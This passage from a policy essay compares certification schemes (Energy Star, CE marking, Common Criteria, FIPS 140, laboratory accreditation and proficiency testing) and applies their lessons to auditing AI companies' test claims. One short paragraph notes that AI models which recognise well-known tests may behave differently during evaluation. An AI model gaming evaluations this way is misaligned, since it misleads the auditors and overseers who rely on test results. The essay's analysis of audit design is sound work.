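One of the 15 was a gasoline-powered alarm clock called Black Gold. It was 18 inches high, about the size of a small generator, and in the application GAO described it as "surprisingly quiet". An automated system handled the application, and staff looked at an entry only if its figures were unusual. The clock's figures were plausible, so EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read the description.

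Energy Star staff also did little to check unusual or incomplete applications. GAO claimed that its dehumidifier was 20 percent more efficient than the best one on the program's list. Staff emailed the invented firm to ask whether this was right, and approved the dehumidifier when the firm said yes. They also approved an air cleaner whose picture on the firm's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. GAO had left out the file number requested on the form from Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organization, to show that the air cleaner met an ozone standard. Staff again accepted an assurance by email.

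Outside verification stopped two products. GAO claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute had tested its fan, but program staff checked with the institute and learned that it had not. They rejected a fluorescent bulb because it had no certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner was approved because nobody contacted Underwriters Laboratories.

Officials told GAO that the threat of prosecution would deter false claims. But the warning on the forms cited the wrong title of the US Code, and some forms had no warning.

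Green Building Advisor reported another defense, from an official who said that the fake products posed no problem for consumers because they didn't exist. This defense has some merit. GAO showed that a company could easily get the label by lying, but it didn't measure how many real makers were lying or test the program's checks on products already in shops. However, real companies did trust the listings, and one asked to place large, recurring orders for a power adapter with an invented firm.

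### Certification before sale, testing after it

EPA and the Energy Department had already agreed in September 2009 to require more testing, so the covert test can't be the only reason for the rules that followed. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) describes these rules, which took effect on 1 January 2011. A maker now needs test results from a laboratory that EPA recognizes as competent. A certification body, an outside organization that reviews the results, must approve the product before the maker can use the label. EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* counts more than 20 certification bodies and more than 500 laboratories.

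The certification bodies also re-test a share of the labeled models every year. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2026) lists a minimum of 10 percent for boilers and ceiling fans. EPA may nominate up to half of the models, and the certification bodies draw the rest at random, much as the Gujarat trial did with its back-checks. A maker whose product fails has 20 days to accept or dispute the result. If the product loses the label, the maker must immediately stop shipping labeled units. EPA also publishes the model's name, and the maker may lose government contracts.

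*ENERGY STAR Disqualifications on the Rise*, by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises companies on environmental rules, gives the number of disqualified products up to 2015. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) gives the number for 2023, which may have been counted differently.

| Year | Lighting products | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 127 | 31 |
| 2011 | 178 | 22 |
| 2012 | 277 | 46 |
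| 2013 | 202 | 36 |
| 2014 | 96 | 51 |
| 2015 | 101 | 169 |
| 2023 | 45 | 29 |

These numbers depend on how hard EPA looks for violations as well as on how honest manufacturers are. EPA disqualified 75 windows, doors and skylights in 2015, compared with one the year before. Compliance can't have worsened that much in a year, and Beveridge & Diamond suspect tougher enforcement.

Compliance rates are easier to compare. Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013) put the overall rate at 93 percent in 2012, and EPA found a rate of 94 percent among the 1,218 models it had results for in 2023. If EPA nominates models it already suspects, the rate for all labeled products is probably higher. The rate also varies widely between products. Bulbs, light fittings and decorative lights made up 132 of the models tested in 2023 but 45 of the 74 disqualified, though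 some of the disqualified models may have failed a test in an earlier year.

Makers still hire the certification bodies that check their products, a conflict of interest the reform left in place. AHRI, a trade association of heating and cooling manufacturers, took the 97.2 percent compliance rate of its certified products in 2012 as proof of its program's integrity. But a lenient certifier would also report a high rate, and only a second test by someone else could distinguish a lenient certifier from a rigorous one.

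### Makers' objections and the fight over the program

Manufacturers complained about the cost of outside certification, and some told GAO they might put the label on fewer products. They also objected that Energy Star had effectively become a regulation. Many said they couldn't sell in some markets without the label, yet a company that lost it had no independent body to appeal to before going to court. GAO interviewed only 23 manufacturers and warned that they might not be typical, but it responded to the second objection by recommending that EPA consider an independent review. EPA neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

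In 2025 the Trump administration tried to end the program. KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, local governments and advocacy groups had signed a letter asking it not to. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that a private company would take over if people found the label useful, citing Consumer Reports. But Congress gave the program about $33 million in early 2026, slightly more than in 2024.

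The Energy Department became the lead agency on 3 March 2026, and EPA's *ENERGY STAR* says the handover will be complete by July 2027. Losing experienced staff has already slowed the certification of new products. The latest verification results on EPA's page about its integrity efforts are for 2023. Many manufacturers fought for the program even though they could have saved money by letting it end. This suggests that a label people believe is worth more to manufacturers than the cost of testing, though the rebates that come with the label may also have influenced them.

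### When a maker's own word is enough

Self-certification can work if the claim is measurable, outsiders can check it cheaply later, and the maker loses more from a false claim than it gains. Suppose a maker sells 100,000 refrigerators a year with a label they don't qualify for, and earns an extra $5 on each, or $500,000 in total. If the program tests 10 percent of models each year, cheating is unprofitable on average only if getting caught costs the maker more than $5 million. A maker that cheats on 20 models is easier to deter, because the program has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of testing at least one of them within a year.

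The European Union's CE marking combines self-certification with outside checks. A maker that puts the letters CE on a product declares that the product meets the EU's legal requirements. Makers of most electrical goods can do this without outside approval, but they must keep a technical file for the authorities, who can also test products on sale and order them off the market. Makers of riskier products, such as pacemakers, also need approval from a notified body, an outside organization that a national government has designated.

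CE marking can fail even with a notified body. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, was inspecting its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, so PIP could hide the silicone. French officials uncovered the fraud only in 2010. Testing a few finished implants would probably have exposed it much sooner. EU rules now require unannounced inspections of companies that make such devices.

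The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when later checks can't replace early ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do some certification work on its behalf, because it can't hire enough experts to check everything. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but didn't tell the agency. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

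Delegation was only part of the cause. The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became safer, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's own staff. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, but only after the deaths. A competitor could not easily have found the flaw by buying the product, as LG's competitors could, and the most useful evidence was in Boeing's own simulator records.

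### AI developers' own test results

AI companies usually publish their own test results when they release a model. This is self-certification unless somebody outside the company checks the results, even if the company tested carefully. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

Outsiders can re-test some of these claims. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. After the model's release in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, got about 10 percent. This didn't prove OpenAI's figure false, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and Epoch used an updated set of problems. An Energy Star laboratory follows a fixed procedure, so a large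 gap between two results means something is wrong. Without agreed settings for AI tests, a company can nearly always explain such a gap.

| Claim | Can outsiders re-test it after release? |
|---|---|
| The model scores 80 percent on a public coding test | Yes, if the company states the version, settings and tools |
| The model refuses to help with cyberattacks | Partly, but the company may block the testers or change the safeguards |
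| The model couldn't help with an attack even without safeguards | Only with special access, unless anyone can download the model |
| The company kept the test questions out of the training data | Not directly, without the training records |
| The company monitors how its staff use the model | No, without access to the company |

GAO cited findings that manufacturers could manipulate energy tests by using computer controls to make appliances behave differently during a test. Repeating the same test wouldn't expose this, because the appliance would respond the same way. AI models that recognize a well-known test pose the same problem, so a second evaluator needs some tests that neither the model nor the company has seen.

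Penalties for false AI claims are weaker than the loss of an Energy Star label. A company whose score proves wrong may be embarrassed, but it can keep selling the model. California's 2025 law SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the state would probably need a whistleblower or a court order to discover that a claim about internal practice was false.

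California could also use GAO's method on the evaluators it plans to designate under SB 813. Investigators could invent a small AI company, give it a freely available model and some false safety records, and see which evaluators noticed. A careless evaluator might approve the company based on an email, as the Energy Star staff did with the air cleaner. The test wouldn't show whether an evaluator could resist pressure from a large client, because an invented startup has no future business to offer.

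Off-the-shelf testing doesn't work for a model that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, for example through its use in the company's own systems. An outsider who wants to check what happened during training or internal use needs access to the company's staff and to its logs, which the company must have kept.

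## Vendor-paid security laboratories under Common Criteria and FIPS 140

Security laboratories have had this kind of access for decades. To evaluate a firewall, they read the vendor's design documents, set the device up on a bench and try to make it do things it shouldn't. But the vendor chooses the laboratory and pays it.

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security claims of IT products, from operating systems to smartcards. FIPS 140, a US government standard that Canada also uses, covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect the keys. Under both, the vendor hires an accredited laboratory, and a government body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. Many government buyers can't choose a product without a certificate, so it is also a regulatory licence.

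Originally, the buyer evaluated the product. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most security certification standards in banking to a 1970 report, which recommended that the agency that would use a computer control the tests. From 1985 to 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, evaluated computers for government use at public expense. Vendors could not choose an easier examiner, but an evaluation could take two or three years, and *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020) says the approved products were always obsolete. European governments let vendors hire commercial laboratories instead, and Common Criteria adopted that model in the 1990s. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor who became the scheme's best-known critic, called vendor-arranged evaluation a "pernicious innovation". But it responded to a real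 problem, since a certificate for an obsolete product is of little use.

### From security target to certificate

A firewall company that wants a Common Criteria certificate first writes a security target, a document that lists parts of the product and the security functions the company claims for them. The laboratory examines only what the document lists. The company can also claim that its product meets a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for a class of products such as firewalls.

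Traditionally, the company also chose an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the company's claims about the product. A product with modest claims can therefore receive a high level. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the functions work, while EAL7 requires a formally verified design. Commercial products rarely go above EAL4.

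Next the evaluators follow the vendor's instructions to set up the product, and start testing. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of how evaluations go wrong, gives typical examples. In one, the security target lists twelve encryption options, but the evaluator finds only nine. In another, the evaluator presents the device with a deliberately broken digital certificate to see whether the device rejects it, and for the right reason.

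The laboratory sends a detailed technical report to the national authority, which in the United States is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). If the authority agrees with the findings, it issues the certificate and publishes a shorter report along with the security target. The laboratory's full report stays confidential. More than thirty countries recognize each other's certificates up to a limited level of assurance, so a vendor needn't repeat the process in each one. An evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

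FIPS 140 has four levels of its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart review the laboratories' reports. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, a laboratory must pay a cost-recovery fee before the review starts. This fee is less worrying than the vendor's payment to the laboratory, because nobody can choose to pay a more lenient reviewer instead.

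### What the Windows 2000 certificate covered

In October 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, with an extra requirement for fixing flaws. Microsoft told customers in its *Overview* of the result that a higher level means more confidence that a product's security functions will work correctly and effectively.

However, the laboratory checked only a modest claim. Microsoft had chosen the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and explicitly not for protection against determined, well-funded attackers. The profile also assumed that every other system the computer communicated with was under the same management. By 2002 most offices had many computers connected to the internet, which didn't fit that assumption.

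The laboratory seems to have been careful. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), it ran all of Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations and devised more for areas it thought Microsoft had neglected. The profile required only EAL3, so Microsoft paid for a more thorough examination than it needed. But the laboratory was examining how Windows handled cooperative users, so buyers couldn't learn from the extra scrutiny how well Windows would resist criminals.

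Microsoft partly set the requirements its product was evaluated against. It chose the profile and wrote the security target, but it didn't write the profile. A buyer who saw only "EAL4" would have learned nothing about either document. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist who criticized the certificate at the time, thought the official wording made this worse. In *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), he described a kind of "grade inflation" in which the scheme's supporters modestly exaggerated what each level achieved because they feared people would think assurance was impossibly difficult.

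Microsoft and other vendors have also had narrower evaluations. Anderson and Fuloria report in *Certification and Evaluation* that the laboratory evaluated an earlier system, Windows NT, on workstations without disks, a configuration few customers would have wanted. They also describe the IBM 4758, a device for protecting banks' cryptographic keys and the first product to reach level 4 of FIPS 140. Anderson and other researchers found ways to extract keys by attacking its software. The certificate covered only the hardware, which most of IBM's customers hadn't realized.

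Something similar happened in 2010 with encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that had FIPS 140-2 certificates. The encryption was sound, but the program that checked the password ran on the user's computer. Researchers at the German firm SySS found they could make this program unlock a drive without the password. NIST initially thought the fault lay in the program, outside the module it had certified. That may have been correct, but people buy encrypted drives to keep strangers from reading their files, and they have no reason to care where the certified module ends.

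### Do vendors shop for lenient laboratories?

Anderson argued that vendors look for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. This differs slightly from rating shopping in bonds, because a vendor normally can't see several laboratories' verdicts before choosing one and has to go by their reputations. Anderson wrote that evaluations were almost impossibly difficult in Germany and much easier in Spain and Hungary, and that a German evaluation cost perhaps three times as much as a Hungarian one. Mutual recognition makes such differences useful to vendors, since a certificate from an easy country also counts in many of the strict ones.

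In theory, a national authority can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cuts corners. Anderson said this had never happened. One reason may be that withdrawing a licence would embarrass the authority. He and Fuloria describe a dispute over digital tachographs, which record how long truck drivers have been at the wheel. British and German officials thought the French proposals were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. To object, the British government would have had to cast doubt on a laboratory it had licensed itself, and it let the French have their way.

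Buyers don't always penalize lenient testing either. If thieves defeat a bank's certified equipment, the bank can argue in court that it followed industry standards and wasn't negligent. A lenient laboratory's certificate may serve that purpose as well as a strict one's.

This criticism is plausible, but it rests largely on the observations of one expert, Anderson, who was well informed and very critical. He said that nobody inside the system could discuss the differences between countries without causing a diplomatic incident. That may be true, but it also makes his claim hard to check.

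Defenders of the scheme point to the government review. For Windows 2000, validators from the Aerospace Corporation attended the evaluators' meetings and reviewed the test plans and successive drafts of the report. This oversight would make it harder for a laboratory to pass a bad product than if it reported only to the vendor. But the validators reviewed the laboratory's evidence and, unlike the colleges in Gujarat, didn't repeat the measurements.

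Government review also covers only products that someone submits for it. British banks described their card payment terminals as "Common Criteria Evaluated". The relevant protection profile required tampering with a terminal to cost at least $25,000, but researchers defeated one with a small hole and a paperclip. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw the scheme, replied that a laboratory had evaluated the terminals but no authority had certified them. The banks' trade association kept the laboratory's name and results secret. GCHQ was right about the distinction, but it hadn't stopped the banks from using the scheme's name.

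*Common Criteria*, a post on Adam Shostack's blog, quotes an official named Schaffer as saying that every product that had completed an American evaluation at the time had passed, and that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30 percent of them. A perfect pass rate can occur even when testing is rigorous, because a vendor can fix problems until its product passes, or give up without a published result. If the 30 percent figure is right, vendor-paid evaluation does some good even though every product that completes it passes.

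### Standard profiles instead of levels

The United States has since made it harder for vendors to choose a convenient scope. NIAP stopped using assurance levels and now requires "exact conformance", meaning that a product must meet the protection profile for its category with no requirements added or removed. The profile comes with detailed test instructions, so reviewers know which tests a laboratory should have done, and the laboratory can't easily skip one to please its client. Buyers can also compare two firewalls because both vendors had to make the same claims.

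In exchange, buyers lose the deeper examinations that vendors could pay for and get credit for under the old levels, because exact conformance stops at the same depth for everyone. Patel says the search for unknown weaknesses in these evaluations is quite shallow. The evaluators look up published vulnerabilities in the product and then try some attacks, assuming an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. They can't follow detailed instructions for this search, because nobody can write down the steps for finding an unknown flaw. A laboratory therefore has the most freedom to go easy on a client in this search, which is also where effort matters most.

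Laboratories also test hard-to-reach functions less thoroughly. For example, to check how a device reacts when its source of random numbers fails, an evaluator may need a special version of the device from the vendor, and the version that customers buy could behave differently. The certificate doesn't show which requirements the laboratory tested thoroughly and which it could barely test.

Anderson was unimpressed by the industry-wide profiles that began to appear in 2015, and said that vendors had completely captured the scheme outside Europe. His favorite example was a certified fax machine that works like an ordinary one and doesn't encrypt faxes. Britain stopped licensing laboratories and issuing certificates in 2019, after concluding that certificates were neither necessary nor sufficient for security.

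He thought evaluators should want the product to fail. NASA, for instance, hired contractors to look for bugs in its crewed spaceflight software and paid them a bonus for each one they found. Like pay for accuracy, such a bonus might conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's rule on payments, even though it rewards only finding faults. The main danger is that contractors paid per bug will report many trivial ones, which paying more for severe bugs could discourage.

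Anderson and Fuloria also suggested letting the buyers who would bear the losses choose the certifier. A power company, for example, knows a good deal about the control equipment it buys and suffers heavy losses if a saboteur gets in. The oil company Shell had already agreed to favor suppliers whose equipment one particular firm had certified.

### Flaws in certified products

In 2017 researchers announced a flaw, known as ROCA, in software that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. The flaw made some secret keys much easier to work out. The chips had certificates at high assurance levels and were inside many other certified products, including Estonia's national identity cards.

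*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) examines why Estonia learned of the danger so late. A memo sent to EU governments in June 2017 listed two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government found out only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with their cards. By following references between certificates, the researchers traced the two products to the chip inside them, and from there to more than a hundred other certificates. The certificate for Estonia's cards wasn't among them, because the cards used a different chip with the same faulty software.

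Another flaw in Infineon's software became public in 2024. Chips gave off faint signals while signing data, and an attacker with specialized equipment and physical access to the device could use them to recover the secret key. The security firm NinjaLab, which found the flaw, said it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Evaluators at those levels are supposed to look for this kind of leak, but a laboratory can often reuse results from an earlier evaluation of the same component, so laboratories probably didn't do a new search each time.

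Famous failures can't show how well a scheme works overall. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quoted Shapiro as saying that the evidence so far suggested the evaluations were a waste of time and resources, and that he would be extremely happy to see evidence to the contrary. Janovsky and colleagues provide a little such evidence. They used software to match 5,356 current and expired Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities, and found vulnerabilities in 362 of the products, or about 7 percent. The true share is surely higher, because the software could find only 684 of the products in the database.

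About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities had become public before the product received its certificate. The matching was approximate, so this figure may overstate how many known flaws the certified products had. If version 5.1 had a flaw, for example, the software counted version 5.1.2 as having it too, although the vendor might have fixed it by then.

The researchers also compared assurance levels with vulnerabilities discovered while a certificate was valid. A product's level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02), but those in products with higher levels were less severe on average (−0.28). Thorough evaluation may prevent some of the worst flaws, or vendors who pay for a high level may have been more careful to begin with. The comparison left out smartcards, which hold many of the highest certificates, because their makers seldom report flaws to the database.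 The researchers also didn't compare certified products with uncertified ones, so the study can't show whether certification as a whole makes products safer.

The same data could help test Anderson's claim about easy laboratories. Many of the certification documents identify the laboratory, so researchers could check whether products evaluated by some laboratories later turned out to have more serious flaws than similar products evaluated by others.

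### When a security patch invalidates the certificate

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. For Windows 2000, this meant Service Pack 3 and a single additional patch. When Microsoft released the next security patch, a customer could either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers now knew about. If a vendor patches its product every month and the evaluation takes nine months, the certified version is nine patches behind when the certificate arrives, and may be the least secure version still in use.

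Vendors can extend a certificate to cover minor changes without a new evaluation, but this takes time. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates for products found to have a vulnerability after certification. One vendor had left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another used an update three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Several argued that a flaw fell outside the scope of the evaluation, and gave their reasons in a non-public document.

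A change in the standard can also make certificates outdated. NIST stopped accepting new products under FIPS 140-2 in 2022. Its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a "historical" list after 21 September 2026. Government agencies may keep using modules on that list in existing systems. But in July 2026, two months before the deadline, 285 modules were waiting in FIPS 140-3 review and another 234 were still in laboratories, according to FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for government use.

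FedRAMP advised suppliers caught in the queue either to switch early to a module still under review or to stay with the historical one, and to record either choice as a risk. This was sensible, since a module doesn't become less secure just because its certificate retires. But because the queue had grown so long, the government had to let suppliers go without the current certificate that its rules normally require.

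### Who writes an AI company's claims?

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose measure something different from the levels that NIAP gave up, although both scales run from weak to strong and are easy to use in advertisements.

| | Common Criteria levels | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|
| What increases with the level | How thoroughly the laboratory checks the vendor's claims | The auditor's access, the breadth of the audit and the auditor's independence from the company's own statements |
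| Highest level | A formally verified design | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company |
| Who sets the scope | The vendor, within any protection profile it claims to meet | The auditor can adjust it as problems emerge |
| What the result covers | One version in one configuration | The audited systems and practices, while stated assumptions hold |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, an auditor can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Level 2 requires more confidential information and an assessment of risks across the company. Higher levels require broader audits, so a company couldn't get the highest level for a tiny part of its business, the way a vendor could under Common Criteria. It could still get level 1 for such a small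 part, and most audits would begin at that level.

Suppose an AI company claims that its safeguards stop people from using its model for cyberattacks. It asks an auditor to test the chat version in English, one request at a time, and the auditor reports finding nothing wrong. A customer who sees "level 1" in an advertisement may be using the company's programming tool, which can run commands on a computer for hours and which the auditor did not test.

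A protection profile for AI could prevent this by requiring every company to make the same claim about all the ways it offers a model. It could also specify the attacker, for example a team of three security experts with 100 hours and ordinary customer accounts. The results would then be comparable even if the companies chose their own auditors. But the profile might end up as undemanding as the one for fax machines unless somebody other than the companies had the final say over it.

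Writing such a profile would be hard. Patel points out that Common Criteria tests work through lists, such as the encryption methods a firewall accepts, and that nobody can list everything a trained AI model might do. A profile could specify the attacker, the time allowed and how auditors report their results, but the auditors would still have to decide where to look.

AI models may also change faster than the products that are already hard to certify under Common Criteria. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would periodically audit things that change slowly, such as a company's management, add reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the model itself automatically.

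A rule that any change cancels the result would recreate the problem with patches. If users find a way round a model's safeguards the day after an audit, the company should fix it at once and shouldn't lose its audit result for doing so. An auditor could let the result stand for a few weeks after an urgent fix while it reran its automated tests, and require a new audit only for a new model or a major change in what the model can do. The company would be tempted to describe every change as minor, just as software vendors argue that a flaw is out of scope, so the auditor would need to see a record of all changes and decide for itself when its findings no longer applied.

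## Accreditation and proficiency testing of laboratories

Accreditation is the usual way to check an evaluator. Laboratories need it before they can evaluate the security of products under Common Criteria or FIPS 140, or test refrigerators for Energy Star. An outside body inspects the laboratory before accrediting it and returns every year or two. Many accredited laboratories also have to take part in proficiency testing, in which an organizer sends every participant the same sample and looks for outliers in their results.

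### Who checks whom

Accreditation bodies assess the laboratories that test products and the certifiers that use the results. ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, publish one standard for laboratories and another for certifiers.

| Organization | What it does | Standard it must meet | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | Measures a product or sample | ISO/IEC 17025 | An accreditation body |
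| Product certifier | States that a product meets a standard | ISO/IEC 17065 | An accreditation body |
| Proficiency-testing provider | Sends out samples and compares laboratories' results | ISO/IEC 17043 | An accreditation body |
| Accreditation body | Assesses the other three | ISO/IEC 17011 | Other accreditation bodies |

Accreditation bodies have nobody above them, so they review one another. Those that pass sign an agreement to recognize each other's accreditations, which lets an importer in Canada rely on a report from an accredited laboratory in Korea. Until recently, one international organization, ILAC, ran the agreement for laboratories and another, IAF, ran the one for certifiers. The two merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), which began full operations on 1 January 2026 with a single agreement. According to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, they decided to merge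 in 2019, and the new organization has admitted 156 accreditation bodies. It still relies on peer review, and reviewers may hesitate to be harsh because they will be reviewed themselves.

### An accreditation visit

A laboratory applies for accreditation in a list of specific tests, called its scope. The scope matters because a laboratory can be good at one test and bad at another. *Proficiency Testing for Trace Elements in Clinical Matrices*, which describes New York State's program, reports that mercury is hard to measure in urine, while measurements of mercury in blood are among the most successful.

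The assessors first read the laboratory's procedures. On site, they might pick a report from last spring and work backwards, asking which technician did the test, who trained her, which thermometer she used and when someone last checked it against a more accurate one. They also watch staff carry out tests. The laboratory must correct any failings they find, and people who weren't on the visit decide whether to accredit it. Assessors normally have to return within two years and repeat the full assessment within five. The laboratory usually knows the date in advance, which gives it time to prepare.

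To show that it is impartial, a laboratory must identify the pressures that could bias its results and explain what it does about them. Assessors may ask who owns it, whether anyone's bonus depends on keeping a client happy, and whether a sales manager can change a result. The rules for certifiers are stricter and bar them from advising clients on the products they certify. But the standards for laboratories and certifiers both allow the client to pay. The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, also doesn't require a laboratory to be separate from the manufacturer, so a heater company can get its own laboratory accredited. An AI company's testing team could in principle be accredited too, while still reporting to the executives who want to release the model.

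Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told Fathom that people will always suspect a loss of impartiality in a "pay-for-play business". He answered that accreditors oversee the audit firms and make sure everyone follows the rules. But laboratories and certifiers also pay the accreditors, through application fees, annual fees and charges for their visits.

The conflict of interest is milder than in credit ratings because an accreditor with a thousand clients loses little revenue if one leaves. In the European Union, each country has at most one national accreditation body, which can't make a profit or compete with those in other countries, so a laboratory normally has no other accreditor to turn to. In the United States, several accreditors compete for the same laboratories. If competition makes them lenient, laboratories that chose certain accreditors should do worse in proficiency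 tests.

### How to find the laboratory that measures badly

A visit shows how a laboratory works, while a proficiency test shows whether it gets the right answer. The organizer gives each result a score:

z = (x − X)/σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value (the organizer's best estimate of the right answer), and σ is the standard deviation the organizer expects among competent laboratories. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and at 3 or beyond the laboratory has to find out what went wrong. If competent laboratories' results follow a bell curve, about one in 20 of their scores will fall beyond ±2 by chance, but only about one in 370 will fall beyond ±3.

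Suppose five evaluators run the same benchmark on the same AI model and report scores of 60, 61, 62, 63 and 70 percent. With X = 62 and σ = 2, their z-scores are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 4, so the last evaluator would need to explain its result.

The result depends heavily on how the organizer sets X and σ. If the organizer used the mean and standard deviation of the five scores, X would be 63.2 and σ about 4.0, and the last evaluator would pass with a z-score of 1.7. With only five participants, no z-score calculated this way can exceed 1.8, because an extreme result also inflates σ. Organizers can avoid this by setting σ in advance. A statistical standard from GSO, the Gulf states' standards organization, lists expert judgment and experience from earlier rounds among the ways to set the criteria.

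A bigger problem is that the majority may be wrong. For example, the first four evaluators may have cut the model off before it finished its answers, and 70 may be the true score. Judging evaluators against the consensus value would then fail the only one who did the test properly. The same standard therefore has a section on comparing the assigned value with an independent reference value.

Proficiency tests help the public less directly than they help laboratories, because organizers often keep the results confidential. *Reliability of Morphological and PCR Methods for the Official Diagnosis* describes a European comparison of laboratories that identify a beehive pest, but refers to each laboratory only by a random number.

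### Does proficiency testing work?

US clinical laboratories have the longest experience of large-scale compulsory proficiency testing. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, a laboratory that keeps failing on a particular test can lose the right to perform it. Medical Laboratory Observer's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing* notes that proficiency testing is the only external indicator of performance that the law requires.

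There is little evidence that proficiency testing improves laboratories. Westgard, which trains laboratory staff in quality control, says that no strong scientific literature establishes its value and that much of the evidence is anecdotal. The effect is hard to study partly because, where the law requires nearly all laboratories to take part, researchers have no similar group to compare them with.

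There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether laboratories that do well on proficiency tests also do good work the rest of the time. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) reported that the Centers for Disease Control had sent laboratories some test samples openly by mail and hidden others among ordinary patients' specimens. Laboratories that did well on the mailed samples did not necessarily do well on the hidden ones. But when the mailed samples revealed that a laboratory was doing poor work, a visit by trained staff could be very effective at finding the cause.

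For *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues sent the same blood samples to up to 42 certified laboratories twice, once openly as test samples and once disguised as patients' blood. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per deciliter or 10 percent of the target, whichever was larger. By this standard, the laboratories got 4.5 percent of the open samples wrong and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones.

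In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed measurably differently on the two kinds of sample. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent of laboratories take special care over known samples, but that in most cases the difference is too small to matter to patients. That conclusion seems a little generous, since 7 of the 22 passed the open test overall but would have failed the disguised one.

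A pilot study of laboratories that measure lead in dust and paint gave similar results. EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes how 12 customers of accredited laboratories hid test samples among their own. The samples came from the same batches as a recent open round, in which all the laboratories had reported acceptable results. This time about 11 percent of results fell outside the accepted range. A few laboratories produced these results, and all 11 of the bad paint results came from three of the ten laboratories that analyzed paint.

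Laboratories can do better on a proficiency test sample if they recognize it. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* mentions anecdotal evidence that some stop other work and recalibrate their instruments first. A laboratory may also measure the sample several times and report the average, although it measures a customer's sample only once. If single measurements vary with a standard deviation of σ, about one in 22 will get a z-score beyond 2, compared with about one in 16,000 averages of four measurements. US rules tell clinical laboratories to test these samples in the same way and as many times as patients' specimens, but a regulator can't easily tell whether they do.

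Special care probably explains only part of the difference. A disguised sample passes through the ordinary mail room and paperwork, where errors can also occur. In the EPA pilot, some of the most extreme results were reporting errors. Customers would still have used those numbers to decide whether a house was safe, so a test that includes the paperwork is more realistic.

Blind tests are harder to run because the organizer needs real customers to send the samples. EPA's contractors found that many customers were small firms with little time to spare, and the contractors had to reimburse them for the laboratory fees.

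### Fake crimes in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory independent of the police, solved this problem by having its quality division create mock cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the program, which covers six sections of the laboratory and supplements the yearly tests required for accreditation.

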